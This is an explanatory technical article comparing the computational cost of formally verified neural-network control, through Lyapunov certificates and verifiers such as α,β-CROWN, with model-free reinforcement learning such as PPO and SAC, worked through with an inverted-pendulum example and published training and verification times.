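# The computational cost of formally verified control compared with model-free reinforcement learning

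## What is being compared, and how the cost is counted

Formally verified control means building a controller for a machine, such as a drone or a robot arm, together with a mathematical proof that the machine will meet a stated requirement. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts the controller until the rewards are high. This method uses no equations for how the machine moves and yields no proof. Both methods can produce a neural network that flies a drone. The proof rules out certain failures in advance, under stated conditions, but producing it takes computation that ordinary training does not need.

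Control engineers have proved the stability of simple linear controllers for generations, often by hand. Proofs about a neural network generally need a computer, because the network is a large nonlinear function with no convenient algebraic form. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) found provably stable controllers for several simulated robots, and *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) did so for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, in two and three dimensions. Both also used a much smaller test system, a pendulum balanced on its end. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still tests its method on the pendulum, along with a path-tracking task.

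### A pendulum that must stay upright

A rigid rod turns on a pivot with a motor, and the motor has to keep the rod pointing straight up. Two numbers describe its state at any moment: the angle θ from the vertical, and the angular velocity ω, the rate at which that angle changes. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) models the motion with equations equivalent to

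$$m\ell^{2}\,\frac{d\omega}{dt}=u+mg\ell\sin\theta-\beta\omega,\qquad \omega=\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where u is the motor's torque, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), ℓ is the length (0.5 m), m is the mass (0.15 kg) and β is a damping coefficient (0.1) that stands for friction. The motor can exert at most 6 newton-metres (Nm) in either direction. Time advances in steps of 0.05 seconds.

The torque limit largely determines how hard the task is. Gravity exerts the most torque when the rod is horizontal, at mgℓ, or about 0.74 Nm for this rod, so a 6 Nm motor has roughly eight times the strength it needs to hold the rod at any angle. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) sets the limit for the same task at either 8.15 mgℓ, which is again 6 Nm for this rod, or 1.02 mgℓ, which leaves a margin of two percent. A further version allows only a third of mgℓ, which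 is too little to hold the rod still beyond about 19 degrees from the vertical.

A *policy*, or *controller*, is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For the pendulum, the policy is a small neural network that takes in θ and ω and outputs a torque. The *closed loop* is the policy and the pendulum together. The torque changes the angle, which changes the next torque, and so on twenty times a second.

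A policy can look right in every state and still fail in the closed loop. For example, a crude policy that always pushes towards the vertical at the full 6 Nm pushes in the correct direction every time, but one step of full torque changes the rod's speed by about 8 radians per second. If the rod starts at rest, leaning 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to one side, its position can be calculated from the equations. It is still at 0.1 radians after the first step, has crossed to 0.3 radians on the other side after the second, and leans 1.03 radians (59 degrees) after the third.

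Whether that counts as a failure depends on the *specification*, a precise statement of what the closed loop must or must not do. A specification for "stay upright" could be that the rod never leans more than 0.5 radians if it starts with θ within 0.2 radians of the vertical and ω within 0.5 radians per second of zero. The start at 0.1 radians is then a *counterexample* to the crude policy, a concrete state or run that violates the specification. A *formal guarantee* is a proof that the specification holds for every case in a stated set, relative to a stated model. A *verifier* is a program that looks for such a proof or for a counterexample, and it is *sound* if it never declares a false specification proved.

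A proof holds only for its stated model. A proof about a 0.15 kg rod doesn't cover a 0.2 kg rod unless the model allows for a range of masses. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, the proof applies to a neural network that approximates the pendulum's motion. The policy also balanced the rod in simulations using the original equations, but that result was not proved.

Guarantees come in several strengths.

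| Guarantee | What it could establish for the pendulum | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | With 99% confidence, at least 99.9% of random starts stay upright | Rare failures, and starts drawn in some other way |
| Property of the network alone | In every state of a given box, the torque points towards the vertical | Where the rod goes over time |
| Safety for a fixed number of steps | No start in the set leads past 0.5 radians within 20 steps (one second) | Step 21 and everything after it |
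| Safety or stability for all time | No start in the set ever leads past 0.5 radians, or every start settles upright | Whatever the model omits |

The order is only approximate at the top. A property of the network covers every input, but the crude policy above has the property in the table and still topples the rod. A statistical bound allows exceptions, but it applies to the motion itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes verifying a trained network from verifying a network inside a control loop, where the specification concerns the states of the physical system. It separately covers methods that constrain learning in advance, including the *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation.

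The usual way to prove a guarantee that holds for all time is to find a *certificate*, a function whose existence implies the specification and which a verifier can check separately. The best-known kind, a Lyapunov function, assigns each state a number, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. This number falls at every step of the closed loop, just as the energy of a pendulum with friction falls until it comes to rest. A Lyapunov function for the upright position proves that the rod settles there from any starting state in a region called the *region of attraction*. The verifier needs to examine only one step from each state, because the same argument applies to all later steps.

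### Averages and worst cases

Training and proving put different questions to the computer. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that makes an average large,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r(x_k,u_k)\Big],$$

where r is the reward for taking action u in state x at step k, γ is a discount slightly below one, and the expectation runs over starts and chance events. A proof of the specification above has to establish

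$$|\theta_k|\le 0.5\quad\text{for every start in the set and every step }k.$$

A policy that drops the rod from one in a thousand starting states fails the specification, even though its average performance is almost unaffected. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using a leading network verifier for control, similarly notes that learning a policy and its certificate together is much harder than an ordinary learning task, because the specification must hold over the entire domain, while an ordinary task tolerates some errors on the test set.

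*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* sets the pendulum's verification region at 12 radians of angle and 12 radians per second of speed on either side of zero. Suppose the policy fails only in one 0.1 by 0.1 pocket, which is one part in 57,600 of that region. Ten thousand random test starts would miss the pocket with a probability of about 84 percent, and training would be unlikely to correct it. A proof must cover the whole region, including the pocket. If a verifier cut the region into squares of that size, it would have to examine all 57,600 and prove its claim for every point in each, since a test of the centre proves nothing about the corners. The same grid would have 3.3 billion cells for a system with four state variables and about 190 trillion for one with six.

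These counts describe the naive method. Real verifiers avoid most of this work by dividing the state space finely only where they have to. Training also gets harder as systems grow, but it can produce a useful policy without visiting every part of the state space, while a proof must cover all of it.

Training that stops early still leaves a policy, perhaps a mediocre one, whereas an unfinished proof may leave nothing. Some methods reduce this risk by growing the verified region in stages. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* verifies successive rings around an initial region, so an interruption still leaves the last completed ring.

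In February 2018 Paul Christiano published "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", a post on how to keep machine learning systems from ever failing catastrophically, which later appeared on the Alignment Forum. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, summarised the post's view of verification: it gives strong guarantees, but it is hard to know what to specify, and the process takes a lot of computation. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah guessed that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries (evaluations of the model or of the specification) than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment gets more complex. He allowed that the guess is weaker if the training data already cover everything the environment can do, mostly because training itself then takes so much computation.

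The other participant doubted that this holds in general. Verification might add little if the behaviour is hard enough to use nearly all of the model's capacity and the property is easy, meaning that a random model has it or that every model is close to one that has it. Shah agreed that his guess was not always true and so was not a clear obstruction.

Neither of them offered measurements, and they had in mind systems far larger than a pendulum controller, but the distinction still applies. "The torque never exceeds 6 Nm" can be proved in one line for any network, trained or not, if its last layer clips the output to that limit. Almost no random network, however, keeps the rod upright from every start in the set. Two proofs about the same policy can therefore require enormously different amounts of computation, and a statement such as "verification takes a hundred times as much computation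 as training" means little without the specification.

### The overhead ratio

A single figure can hold the comparison together if it counts everything. The *overhead ratio* is the total cost of a policy with a guarantee, divided by the cost of training an unverified policy for the same task:

$$R=\frac{C_{\text{model}}+C_{\text{search}}+C_{\text{check}}+C_{\text{run}}}{C_{\text{train}}}$$

C_train is the cost of ordinary model-free training. All five terms need the same unit, such as hours on one machine, or money if the work runs on different kinds of processors.

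C_model is the cost of building the model the proof refers to. For the pendulum, it is close to zero because the equations are in textbooks. For a machine without good equations, it includes collecting data, fitting a model and bounding its error.

C_search is the computational cost of finding a policy that can be proved correct, along with its certificate if the method uses one. If an engineer first trains a policy in the ordinary way and then tries to verify it, C_search includes that training, so R cannot be less than 1. With other methods, R can be less than 1. For example, the November 2026 pendulum study starts from a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical linear policy computed by solving one matrix equation. Where a good model exists and a linear policy is enough, finding a policy with a proof may well take less computation than learning one by trial and error.

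C_check is the cost of the verifier's final run on the finished policy. Many methods also run a verifier repeatedly during the search and train on the counterexamples it finds, but those runs count as part of the search.

C_run is the computation needed to enforce the guarantee during operation. It is zero for a policy that a verifier has already proved correct, but positive for a shield or for a safety filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find an acceptable action. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) compared a fixed-parameter filter of this kind with networks that learn the policy and the safety conditions together. On a simple simulated system, the filter took longer to run and controlled the system less well.

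*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports its costs in a form that nearly fits the ratio. The method first trains a backup policy that can bring the machine to safety, which took 842 seconds for a unicycle task and 2,409 seconds for a quadrotor. It then trains the main policy, which took around 4 hours for the unicycle and 12 to 13 hours for the quadrotor, using no more than one GPU (a graphics processor, the hardware used for most machine learning). Both phases are search, and the backup policy added only about 5 or 6 percent to the main training time. In operation, each decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the unicycle and 0.62 for the quadrotor. This is negligible for a short mission, but a machine that made 20 decisions a second for a year would spend about 60 hours of computation on them at the unicycle's rate. Only the excess over what an unverified policy would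 need belongs in C_run, which is meaningful only for a stated operating life. The ratio's denominator, C_train, is also missing, because the main training uses the safe method throughout.

An example with invented round numbers shows how the terms can mislead when they appear singly. Suppose that ordinary training takes 10 hours. For the policy with a guarantee, the model takes 5 hours, the search 60, the final check 1, and enforcement over the machine's life 4. Then

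$$R=\frac{5+60+1+4}{10}=7.$$

A paper on these results could accurately report that verification took one hour, a tenth of the training time, even though producing the guaranteed policy took seven times as much computation as producing the unverified one. Making the verifier ten times faster would lower this ratio, R, only from 7 to 6.9, while halving the search would lower it to 4.

The invented split is exaggerated, but its direction agrees with at least one measurement. For the pendulum, *Neural Lyapunov Control* lists a time of 25.5 for learning and 0.6 for the counterexample search, a ratio of more than forty to one. Both times are part of producing the guarantee, so they do not show how much computation the guarantee adds to ordinary training.

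### What makes published times hard to compare

Few papers report all five terms, and the times they do report come from different machines. The pendulum study of November 2026 certifies its results with CPLEX, a commercial optimisation solver. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gives separate times for its own verifier on an ordinary processor and on a GPU. This is good practice, because a method that runs well on a GPU can look far better or worse depending on which time is compared. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports 33 seconds to verify its pendulum policy, and 94 seconds for a version in which the policy observes only part of the state. The same two times appear in the comparison table of *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, which suggests that they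 were copied from the earlier paper rather than measured again. If so, the table compares methods fairly only if the machines were similar.

Units can also obscure the computational cost. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* reports training in milliseconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) and execution in seconds per test set. These figures are enough to rank the methods in the paper, but to get the total training time, a reader has to multiply by the number of epochs and also count the training runs that came before the one in the table.

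That last number is often the largest omission. Researchers try several network sizes, learning rates and certificate shapes, and report the combination that worked. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained certificates with three network architectures and averaged the results over ten random initialisations. The smallest network, a single linear layer of ten neurons, was consistently enough for a linear system with four state variables. On a benchmark whose equations contain non-polynomial terms, the same network had yielded no verified certificate after 10,000 epochs. The paper concludes that the network a problem needs depends more on the dynamics than on the number of variables, so an engineer with a new system cannot choose the right size from the number of variables alone. Some of the training will go into networks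 that fail, and it belongs in C_search. In the invented example, suppose that the 60 hours of search were six attempts of 10 hours each, and only the last succeeded. A paper that counted only that attempt would report an R of 2 instead of 7.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also involves tuning and failed runs, which belong in C_train. Leaving them out makes the guarantee appear to require more extra compute than it does. A fair ratio counts tuning and failed runs for both methods or for neither.

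Timeouts distort averages in a similar way. In the comparison in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas over the real numbers, ran past one hour on two of four trials for the pendulum and on three of four for a system with three state variables. Other entries have no time because a program ran out of memory, hit an internal error or produced an undefined number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two trials finish in 10 minutes each and two stop at the one-hour limit. The average is 10 minutes over the finished trials and at least 35 minutes over all four. Somebody who needs a proof should expect to spend 70 minutes of computing time on each one, since 140 minutes of computation produced two proofs. The number of successes also depends on the limit, since a run that needs 40 minutes succeeds under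 a one-hour limit but fails under the November 2026 study's limit of 15 minutes per run.

Even when times are complete and carefully measured, the policies being compared may not be equally good. For the pendulum with the large torque limit, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* lists 11.3 seconds of verification for an older method and 33 seconds for its successor. The successor certified a region of attraction with an area of 239, against 53 for the older method, so it took less time per unit of certified area (0.14 seconds against 0.21). The paper's own policy has a certified area of 505, out of 576 for the whole box, and its two listed verification times, 12.4 and 1.8 seconds, are both shorter than the successor's.

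Papers also measure the region differently. That paper estimates its area from the share of grid points that fall inside it, while the November 2026 study reports the size of the largest verified box. A long, thin region scores much better by area than by largest box.

A certified region is also smaller than the region where a policy works. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* simulated its pendulum from states outside the verified region of attraction, including some outside the box that the verifier had examined, and the rod still came to rest upright. Tests of an unverified policy normally count every start from which it succeeds. Measuring performance by success in simulation ignores a verified policy's proof, while measuring it by certified area gives an unverified policy a score of zero, even if it balances the rod well.

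## What model-free training costs

Most published figures for the denominator of the overhead ratio come from one algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is still the standard choice for training robots in simulation.

### One pass through the loop

PPO first runs the current policy in many simulated copies of the machine and records every state, action and reward. During training, the policy outputs a range of actions and the program picks one at random, so it sometimes tries something new. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 four-legged robots at once. Each robot ran for 24 time steps of 0.02 seconds before the policy changed, giving a batch of 98,304 steps.

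Next, the program estimates which actions did better than expected. A second network, the critic V, predicts the discounted reward still to come from each state. The surprise at step k is

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k).$$

Suppose the critic predicted 10 for a leaning pendulum. The policy pushed left, received a reward of 1 and reached a state with a predicted value of 9.5. With γ = 0.99, the surprise is 1 + 9.405 − 10, or about 0.4, so the push turned out slightly better than predicted. PPO adds up this surprise and the later ones, weighting each less than the one before, to get the action's estimated *advantage* Â.

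The program then adjusts the policy network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the quantity that PPO maximises as

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_k\hat A_k,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_k\big)\big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. With ε = 0.2, the network gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one round. This limit keeps a single lucky batch from wrecking the policy.

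Rudin and colleagues split each batch into four pieces and passed it through the network five times, making 20 gradient updates. The program then discarded the batch, because the policy that produced it had changed, and collected another. It completed 1,500 rounds in under 20 minutes on one RTX A6000 GPU, simulating 147 million steps, or 34 days of experience for a single robot.

### Where the computation goes

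The cost of this loop is roughly

$$C_{\text{train}}\approx K\,\big[\,N\,(c_{\text{sim}}+c_{\text{net}})+M\,c_{\text{upd}}\,\big].$$

N is the number of environment steps in a run, c_sim is the compute needed to simulate one step, and c_net is the compute needed to evaluate the policy once. M is the number of gradient updates, and c_upd is the compute needed for each. K is the number of complete runs, including repeats with other random seeds and runs used only to tune the settings.

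*ReForge* (2026), a paper on controllers for video streaming, timed each part of training separately. It trained a policy with PPO on 4,096 simulated streams in parallel. With the simulator on one CPU process, each step took 11.3 microseconds: 9.9 for simulation, 0.3 for the policy network and 1.1 for the step's share of the updates. Moving the simulator to an RTX A6000 GPU cut simulation to 1.1 microseconds and left the rest almost unchanged, so training ran 4.5 times faster. Even a simulator that took no time would have made training only about eight times faster than the CPU version. With 64 streams instead of 4,096, the GPU version was 2.5 times slower than the CPU version, because each GPU step has a fixed overhead of about 4.5 milliseconds however many streams share it.

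Step counts alone are a poor measure of computation, because the time and computation per step vary between algorithms and simulators. In *MuJoCo Playground*, a free package of simulated tasks, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a pendulum to swing up with both PPO and SAC, an algorithm that stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly. SAC used 5 million steps and PPO's usual setting was 60 million, but at the measured speeds SAC needs about 152 seconds and PPO about 83. *CaRL* (2025) makes a similar comparison for driving. A policy trained in GIGAFLOW, a very fast simplified driving simulator, needed a trillion steps, which the simulator processed at over a million a second. *CaRL* reached a similar benchmark score with a billion steps in a slower simulator, using about the same total computation.

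K is the hardest factor to find in published work. Running five seeds per task, as Zakka and colleagues did, shows how reliable an algorithm is, but an engineer who wants one policy may need fewer. Tuning is harder to avoid. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *FastTD3* that a reward designed for PPO produced a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with their own algorithm, so they had to strengthen the penalties and train again. As a hypothetical example, testing twenty versions of a reward with three seeds each, at 15 minutes per run, would take 15 hours of computation.

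### Budgets from a pendulum to a humanoid

For humanoid robots, algorithms that reuse old data have overtaken PPO. FastTD3 solved a range of simulated tasks from the HumanoidBench benchmark in under three hours each on one A100 GPU. Earlier algorithms had failed at many of these tasks after 48 hours. *FastDSAC* (2026) timed FastTD3 again on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, where it needed 20.2 hours for nine humanoid and robot tasks, an average of 2.2 hours each.

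The Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, has since become a common test. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025) used FastSAC, a faster version of SAC, to train it to walk on rough ground despite random pushes. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) trained it to climb stairs without seeing them. At a larger scale, *SONIC* (2025) trained a G1 policy to imitate 100 million frames of human motion.

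| Task and algorithm | Motorised joints | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up, PPO, 60 million steps | 1 | One A100 | 83 seconds | 0.02 |
| Simulated humanoid running, PPO, 60 million steps | 21 | One A100 | 11 minutes | 0.18 |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground, PPO, 147 million steps | 12 | One RTX A6000 | Under 20 minutes | Under 0.33 |
| G1 on rough ground, FastSAC | 29 | One RTX 4090 | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
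| G1 on stairs, FlashSAC | 29 | One A100 | 4 hours | 4 |
| G1 imitating human motion, PPO (*SONIC*) | 29 | 128 L40s | 7 days | About 21,500 |

The first two times are 60 million steps divided by the speeds Zakka and colleagues measured. Compiling the program takes one to three minutes on their tasks, so for the pendulum it can take as long as training.

Most of these policies are small networks. FastTD3's policy has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, as does the policy in *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026). Training the salamander policy took 300 million PPO steps and about 1.5 hours on a single RTX 4070. FlashSAC's policy has six layers and, according to Kim and colleagues, 2.5 million parameters.

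The task may need far less compute than *SONIC* used. *SuperMimic* (2026) passed the tracking score of *SONIC*'s released policy within three hours on one H100, using about 7,200 times fewer GPU-hours than *SONIC*. It also used a faster GPU and less than half as much motion data, but those differences explain only a small part of the gap. Most of the reduction appears to come from a *world model*, a network trained to predict the robot's next state. *SuperMimic* can differentiate through this network to compute how each action affects the reward, whereas PPO estimates this from random trials. *SuperMimic* is therefore not model-free in the sense used here, though its policy has no proof either.

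### Faster simulation and the overhead ratio

Rudin and colleagues trained a policy for walking on rough ground in 20 minutes. They list systems from before 2021 that needed 12, 82, 88 and 120 hours. Those times are 36 to 360 times as long, although the tasks and machines differed.

Suppose that verifying such a policy took two hours. If training took 12 hours, the overhead ratio would be about 1.2. If training took 20 minutes, the ratio would be 7, even though verification took just as long and the whole process finished almost 12 hours sooner. A high ratio may therefore reflect short training more than long verification.

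For the pendulum, verification and training take similar amounts of time. Verification took 33 and 94 seconds in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, and training a pendulum to swing up takes about 83 seconds on an A100. The comparison is only rough because the machines and tasks differ, and a pendulum that starts near the top should be easier to train. Still, it suggests that verification alone can take as long as training, even on the smallest standard problem. Faster simulation also reduces the computation needed for verified control when the search for a provable policy includes ordinary training runs.

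Training times are still falling. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, trained the G1 in 0.77 minutes to walk on rough ground, using a world model and four H100s. FastSAC took about 9.5 minutes on one H100 to reach the same target, and PPO did not reach it within an hour. The headline 12.3-fold speed-up compares four GPUs with one. The four-GPU run used 3.1 GPU-minutes, about a third of FastSAC's 9.5. On a single GPU, the new method took 2.5 minutes. These times exclude start-up and compilation, which took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes. The policies have walked only in simulation.

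More hardware can shorten training while increasing total GPU time. Zakka and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube in about 2,080 seconds on one RTX 4090 and 670 seconds on eight H100s. The second run took about a third as long but used 2.6 times as many GPU-hours. An overhead ratio based on wall-clock time would therefore differ by a factor of about three between the two machines for the same task and algorithm.

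### Why the number of state variables does not fix the cost

PPO computes the direction of each update by averaging over sampled steps. The random error of an average over n independent samples is σ/√n, where σ measures how much the samples vary. This error does not depend directly on the number of state variables, whereas each added variable multiplies the size of a naive verification grid. More variables may increase σ, and they usually increase the computation needed to simulate each step, but neither effect follows a fixed formula.

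Training time on the G1 varies widely with the task and the algorithm. FlashSAC learned to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes and to climb stairs in about 4 hours. PPO took about 3 hours to learn to walk and nearly 20 hours to learn to climb stairs. Dimension still matters to some extent. Across 25 simulated tasks, Kim and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well as FlashSAC on low-dimensional robots but clearly worse on hands and humanoids, even though PPO used about three times as much computation.

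Simulating physical contact adds computation to each step. In Playground, the Berkeley Humanoid, a small two-legged robot, trained at 120,000 steps a second on flat ground and 30,000 on rough ground. The simulator has to check every place where the robot might touch the terrain, even where it is not touching.

Sparse reward, which arrives only when the task is nearly done, raises the number of training steps without slowing each one. Playground's acrobot, a two-link pendulum, runs at the same speed with sparse reward as with frequent reward. But if a reward requires 20 correct binary choices in a row, a policy that chooses at random will find it about once in a million attempts, and until then PPO has almost nothing to learn from. Designers often avoid this by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier versions of the task. Rudin and colleagues found it essential to start on easier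 terrain, and moved each robot to harder ground once it had crossed its current patch.

Long horizons make it harder to tell which action led to a reward. The discount factor γ sets how many steps ahead rewards count in training, roughly 1/(1 − γ). In the 15-minute humanoid work, γ = 0.97 (about 33 steps) worked well for walking, while imitating a long dance needed 0.99 (about 100 steps). The same paper attributes the return of multi-hour training times partly to *domain randomization*, which varies masses, friction and other properties in simulation so that the policy still works on a real robot. The policy then has to explore and learn to control many slightly different robots.

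Image input affects nearly every term of the formula. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks, timed one simulated humanoid at 360 to 550 steps a second without cameras and 210 to 278 with three small ones. Images can increase the time for updates even more. When Zakka and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole from images, simulation, rendering and policy evaluation together took 9 percent of the time, and most of the rest was spent updating the image-processing network. Images can also increase the number of steps that training needs. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), reinforcement learning directly from pixels needed roughly 3,000 times more steps than a method that learned by imitation.

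### What the budget leaves out

Model-free training needs no equations, so it can use the simulator as a black box. Rudin and colleagues could therefore replace the physics of their robot's complicated motors with a neural network fitted to predict torques. They could also train in PhysX, even though Zakka and colleagues describe its GPU version as closed-source. A proof about the same robot would need an explicit model of the motors, contacts and terrain, or at least bounds on them.

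Model-free training also provides no guarantee about states it never visited. Kim and colleagues trained a robot hand for a million steps, then ran the finished policy for a million more. The finished policy stayed in a much narrower region of states and actions than training had covered. Good results from running a policy are therefore evidence mainly about the states it normally reaches.

Bohlinger and Peters ran into a failure of this kind. In an early version of their method, every simulated robot added random noise to its actions during training, so the stored data contained no examples of the policy acting without noise, as it does in use. After about 45 minutes of training, the noise-free policy sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61 percent of test episodes. Because their tests happened to include this case, the researchers were able to fix the problem, which they did by removing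 the noise from half of the robots.

Even an excellent test record is only an average over the situations tested. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's driving policy covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The paper's own attempt to reproduce the approach with other software did not match that performance. Gigaflow's figure describes the traffic its simulator generated and gives no bound for a junction or manoeuvre that never came up. Another trillion steps of the same traffic would not provide one.

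## Checking a fixed neural network

The smallest verification problem leaves out the machine and the passage of time. It consists of a trained network N, a box B that gives a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a limit c on the output. The verifier has to prove that

$$N(x)\le c\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }B.$$

For the pendulum, N(x) could be the torque and B a range of angles and speeds. One input in B with N(x) above c disproves the claim, and anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network once. Proving that no counterexample exists takes much more computation. Verifying a closed loop or a Lyapunov condition usually means solving many problems of this kind, or larger ones with the machine's equations built into N.

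### Two neurons, four cases

Many of the networks in this field use the ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU neuron is *on* when z is positive and passes it through unchanged, and *off* when z is negative and the output is zero. Take a network with two inputs and two such neurons:

$$y=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad -1\le x_1,x_2\le 1.$$

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2.5. Each neuron is on for some inputs in the box and off for others, which makes four cases, and y is linear in each.

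| First neuron | Second neuron | y | Upper limit of y in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds 2, so the specification holds. A neuron that can be on or off within the box is *undecided*, and k undecided neurons give up to 2^k cases. Ten undecided neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

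Many of these combinations may be impossible. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, far fewer than the 1,048,576 on-off combinations of 20 neurons. The number of possible regions grows quickly with more inputs and more layers.

### What NP-completeness predicts

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input is quick, but a method that quickly decided the question for every network would also quickly solve every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

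The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ stand for the three parts of a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then a single ReLU computes whether the clause holds:

$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big).$$

The value for each clause equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values, so its output reaches the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with only one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the on-or-off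 choices of the ReLUs rather than the choice of input values.

The theorem implies that any method that is always correct will be slow on some family of networks, unless P = NP. It does not show that trained controllers are such a family, or give a running time for any particular network. The construction also uses one input for each logical variable, so it does not show that networks with two or six inputs are hard.

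Even networks built from 3-SAT problems can be easy to verify in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT problems, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

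### Bounding all the cases at once

A verifier can avoid listing the cases by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. This is *linear bound propagation*, the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. If a neuron's input z ranges from ℓ below zero to u above zero, then

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The line on the right meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. In the example, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2 for each. Substituting gives

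$$y\;\le\;\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3.$$

A cruder method adds up each neuron's largest possible output and gets 2 + 2 = 4. It does not account for how raising x₂ increases one neuron's input and decreases the other's. The linear bound keeps this connection, and x₂ cancels. The resulting bound is still above 2.5, so the specification remains unproved.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function is largest at a corner of the input box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

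The lines depend on each neuron's range, which the verifier can find by treating that neuron as an output and running the same calculation. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward sweep takes about as long as the backward pass that computes a gradient in training.

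### Splitting the box

On a typical control problem, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, using gradients to push many starting points towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes a single bound over the whole box. If that bound is too loose, it uses *branch and bound*, which cuts the box in two, bounds each half, and cuts again wherever the bound still fails. Smaller boxes give the neurons narrower ranges, so the lines fit more closely and more neurons become decided.

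The simplest rule for choosing a cut is to halve the longest side. A rule that usually works better multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the side with the largest product. In the example, x₂ has a coefficient of zero, so this rule always cuts x₁.

| Range of x₁ (x₂ from −1 to 1) | Upper bound on y | Result for y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3.00 | Split |
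| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | Proved |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.80 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.40 | Proved |

Five bounds and three final boxes complete the proof. If the time limit expires before every box is settled, the result is inconclusive.

Cutting boxes only where necessary can save much work, but some problems require cuts along every dimension. Halving a box once along each of n dimensions produces 2^n boxes, which is 4 for n = 2 and 4,096 for n = 12. A second round produces 16 boxes for n = 2 and about 16.8 million for n = 12.

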